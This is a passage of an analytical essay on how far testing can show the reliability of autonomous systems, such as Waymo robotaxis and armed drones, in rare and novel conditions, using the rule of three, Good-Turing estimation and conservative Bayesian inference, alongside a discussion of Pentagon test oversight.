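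Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has per car. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it may have made operators harder to reach while also causing the cars to need them.

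The cars detected their own uncertainty and requested human help, which critics say machines fail to do. Stopping was probably also better than driving blindly through a junction. But the designers had made the fallback depend on requests arriving a few at a time, and one substation fire triggered requests across the city. Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports, so another power cut may not produce the same result.

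A single jammer could make a hundred drones resort to their fallback at once, as the substation fire did with the taxis. If they all turned for home, they might reach the same landing site within a few minutes, and some could run out of battery while waiting to land. If they all held fire, the whole column could cross the bridge. The commander could give them different instructions, so that some returned at once while others circled for ten minutes longer. This would keep some drones over the bridge, but she would lose more of them if the enemy had air defences nearby.

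## What testing can show about rare and new conditions

Before launching the drones, the commander might ask how well they did in tests. Suppose they flew 300 realistic missions to defended bridges and never made a serious mistake. That is a good record, but their true rate of serious mistakes could still be higher than most people would guess.

### Three hundred clean missions

If the drones make a serious mistake on a share p of missions, and the missions are independent, the chance of n missions in a row without a serious mistake is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1%, they would get through 300 missions without one about 4.9% of the time. Statisticians usually reject rates that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so after 300 missions without a serious mistake, they would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

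By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n = 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 300 missions would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit is much looser for any condition that came up on only some of the missions:

| How often the condition occurs | Missions with it, out of 300 | Upper limit on the failure rate in that condition |
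|---|---|---|
| Every mission | 300 | 1% |
| One mission in 10 | 30 | 10% |
| One in 30 | 10 | 26% |
| One in 100 | 3 | 63% |
| Never | 0 | 100% |

The table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the rule of three is too rough for small numbers of tests. If refugees were on the bridge in three of the tests, the drones could have spared them all three times and still be more likely than not to bomb the next group.

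The missions also have to be independent. If 100 drones fly together on three clear mornings, they complete 300 flights without a failure, but the army has tested their shared software in only three sets of conditions. Any change to the software weakens the evidence, because the earlier flights tested the old version.

### Three billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this reasoning to software that lives depend on, such as an airliner's flight controls, where engineers may aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years. They argued that running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because testing cannot show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

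Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If you start with no idea of a system's failure rate, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). So a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another thousand.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the United States rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

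An armed drone can be less reliable than an airliner and still be better than a lieutenant. To show that a drone makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 missions, an army would need to run about 3,000 missions without any. That is possible, so the obstacle to testing for rare failures in known conditions is mostly cost.

### Conditions that haven't come up yet

New conditions are harder to assess, because a test record contains no results for them. But testers can use the record to estimate how often new conditions will turn up. Alan Turing devised the method for this during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

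The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial will include a condition not seen before. It divides the number of conditions that appeared exactly once by the number of trials. If 40 conditions appeared exactly once in 1,000 sorties, the chance that the next sortie will include a new one is about 4%.

This follows from treating one of the 1,000 sorties, chosen at random, as the last. Its condition would have been new to the testers only if none of the other 999 sorties had it. That is true of 40 sorties, so the chance of a new condition on that last sortie is 4%.

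The estimated chance of meeting a new condition depends on how testers sort conditions. They may see "snow" thirty times but "wet snow at dusk with the sun behind the bridge" only once, so recording the more detailed condition raises the estimate. Testers have to guess which differences matter to the software, and a recogniser may react to differences that nobody would think to record.

The estimate also assumes that future sorties come from the same mix as past ones, but an enemy will change that mix. He can look for something that wasn't among the 1,000 sorties and do it every day. In the earlier invented comparison, the machine and the human were equally safe when about 9% of missions were new. At 4%, the commander should send the machine. If the enemy can raise the share above 9%, she should send the lieutenant, but the test record doesn't show whether the enemy can do that.

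### How the American armed forces test AI

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study requested by the U.S. Air Force, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Each project worked out its own methods, although the committee found some of this testing rigorous.

Project Maven was one of the better cases. Its team started without any department-wide guide, borrowed methods from industry and tested every model on data the vendor had never seen. But nobody had set formal performance requirements. According to the National Academies, users accepted a model mainly because they and the team agreed that it had done well enough under operational conditions. That is a sensible way to find out whether a tool works under current conditions, but it shows much less about how the tool will perform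 in a different country.

The study was pessimistic about surprises that an enemy prepares. It found that defences against attacks on AI models work against known attacks and are "not effective for novel attacks", and that some hidden flaws may be undetectable until something triggers them. On the other hand, it pointed out that most research on such attacks assumes free access to the model, which an enemy probably wouldn't have. (He might if a drone landed in his field.)

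It recommended red teams, groups that attack a system before an enemy does, and instruments on fielded systems to record how they perform. The recordings would be very useful if the drone comes home, but they are lost if it flies into its target with its radio jammed.

Repeated testing can also mislead. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that was trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time engineers adjust it after a test, they fit it a little more closely to those places, so it may get worse in the tropics while its test scores go up.

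### Fewer people to check

The services run most weapons tests themselves, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some programmes were removed for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation.

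The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. The reorganisation abolished the section that dealt with emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office oversees only 15 of about 110 fast-track projects for new weapons.

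Hegseth justified the cut by saying that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He has since said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit, because soldiers also die while they wait for better equipment. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety, and GAO reported a greater risk but didn't cite a case of a bad weapon getting through. But a second opinion should help most in new conditions, because an outsider may think of a test that the developers didn't.

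Testing has also become harder for the public to check. By August 2026 the Pentagon's testing office had taken its reports off the open internet, and an official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from them (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). This worry is reasonable for trained systems, because an adversary could use a list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails to defeat it. A senator and a congressman who wrote to Hegseth in protest argued that publication is what gets faults fixed.

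ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require certification of AI systems before the Pentagon buys them, with a standard document listing each system's training data, known failures and suitable uses. Like any record of training conditions, the document would include only what someone thought to write down.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The best reply to all this is that a machine has now passed a very large real-world test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the true rate is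 unlikely to be more than about a seventh of the human rate, if the human estimate is right. For crashes with injuries of any kind, Waymo reports a reduction of 82%.

The record still provides little evidence on deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance, so one fatal crash more or fewer would change the comparison.

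These figures come from the company, but an independent study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, looked at about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*).

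Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes from an earlier period. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off, which is a mechanical failure rather than a perception failure.

Critics mostly question what the comparison means. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an argument that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that overall figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The insurance institute's president thinks that current crash reporting isn't good enough to track a large expansion. These objections don't make it likely that Waymo is worse than human drivers on the roads it uses, but analysts quoted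 by Quartz (2026) note that it uses only city roads the company has mapped beforehand.

### Closed lanes

In an earlier edition of its figures, Waymo described the human comparison as covering surface streets, which excludes freeways. On 5 November 2026, a Waymo car drove into a construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were holding back freeway traffic. California then suspended Waymo's driverless freeway trips as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*).

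Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes. The company counted eleven such incidents in about six weeks and said that none had caused a collision or an injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A table of crashes would therefore omit these incidents, just as a table of civilian deaths would omit a drone strike on an obsolete bridge with nobody on it.

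The other recall followed a crash in May. A police officer waved one of the cars to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. People direct traffic by hand often enough that this condition was rare rather than new, yet hundreds of millions of miles of driving had not revealed the problem.

Both critics and defenders can cite Waymo's record. Its cars mishandled conditions that most learner drivers could manage, yet they are still much safer than people on average. Defenders can add that Waymo found the faults, stopped its freeway trips and sent new software to every car.

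An army would struggle to copy Waymo's approach. Waymo carries paying passengers every day, so it collects millions of ordinary miles between surprises. Most of those surprises end with the car stopping awkwardly, though even stopping caused problems when the power failed across San Francisco. Waymo also has no enemy studying its cars for weaknesses and moving road signs to exploit them. Drones get most of their real operating experience in war, when the mistakes that reveal a fault can also kill people.

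### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the results of the test missions, but engineers usually know more. They may have inspected the drones' rules, run them in a simulator and watched an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with test results by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it after every mission. But few people can honestly state a starting probability for every possible rate.

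Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers make one or two statements they can defend, and the method assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. Suppose they are 80% sure that the drones make a serious mistake on no more than 0.1% of missions, and the commander wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%. The least favourable case is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is just over 1%. After n clean missions, the odds in the drones' favour are

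(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.999 / 0.99)^n.

To be 95% sure, she needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 173 clean missions, compared with about 300 under the rule of three. If the engineers are 90% sure to begin with, 83 missions are enough. If they are only 50% sure, she needs 326, so a weak initial opinion doesn't reduce the testing required.

This method is a fair way to give credit for good engineering, and it makes the engineers state their confidence before the results come in. It can't do much about new conditions. If the engineers' 80% confidence comes from years of summer flying, it is an opinion about summer flying, but the formula applies it unchanged to flying in snow. The test missions also still have to resemble future missions.

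### Simulated missions and hostile testers

A simulator can run a million missions in the time it takes to fly a few dozen. If none of the million fails, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million, but only in the simulated world. Suppose the simulator leaves out smoke, smoke appears on one real mission in 100, and the drones always fail in it. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, and even a billion simulated missions wouldn't reveal it. Three hundred real missions would have a 95% chance of including at least one with smoke.

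Cummings draws the same lesson from self-driving cars, where testing on real roads exposed faults that had gone unnoticed. She warns that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to "catastrophic oversights", and wants governments to build physical test ranges. She doesn't oppose simulators, which are good for finding faults cheaply and for situations too dangerous to stage. A fault that shows up in a simulator is usually worth investigating even if the simulator is inaccurate, but when a simulation finds no faults, the result needs to be checked with physical tests.

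Hostile testers look for a situation that will make the drones fail rather than taking a fair sample, much as the attacking program did with KataGo. The commander may therefore learn more about an enemy from a few dozen missions planned by a clever hostile tester than from 300 typical ones.

Testers who search for a system's failures can't turn the result into a failure rate. If they find none, either the system has few or they were less inventive than the enemy will be, and it is hard to tell which.

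### The untested lieutenant

Nobody has tested the lieutenant on the bridge order either. She may have led thirty exercises without a serious mistake, but by the rule of three, that shows only that her rate of serious mistakes is below about 10%. Armies still give lieutenants command of platoons, although no army would field a drone on the same evidence.

Part of the reason is that commanders judge her on more than her thirty exercises. Armies have watched many lieutenants go to war, so commanders know fairly well how lieutenants as a group behave. A new piece of software may not belong to any such familiar group, and version 7 can differ from version 6 in ways its makers didn't intend.

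Shared human background is a bigger reason that a few tests of a person can stand in for a huge number of others. A commander who sees a lieutenant tell a bus from a tank in July doesn't need to repeat the test in January. They both grew up seeing things in snow, and the commander knows from his own experience that snow doesn't make a bus look like a tank. The same inference would have failed badly with Maven, whose accuracy halved when it snowed. There is good reason, then, to require a machine to pass more tests than a person before trusting it as much.

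But shared background justifies less trust than armies tend to assume. It helps us predict what people do well without thinking, such as recognising a bus, but is a poor guide to whether a tired officer will question what headquarters told her. On the Vincennes, it helped the crew agree on a mistake. A commander may also overrate a lieutenant because they would both miss the same things. Language models are even harder to judge this way, since they sound as if they share our background but can change an answer when someone reorders a list.

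Armies could test how well drones and lieutenants handle surprises. A separate team would invent situations and keep them secret, as in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, then put the drones and lieutenants through the same ones. If the drones responded acceptably to all 60 of 60 surprises, their failure rate on surprises of that sort would probably be below 5%, and the lieutenants' results would show whether 5% is good. The enemy's surprises might still be of a different sort. The team would also have to keep inventing situations, because once developers have trained the drones on one, it no longer tests how they handle something new.
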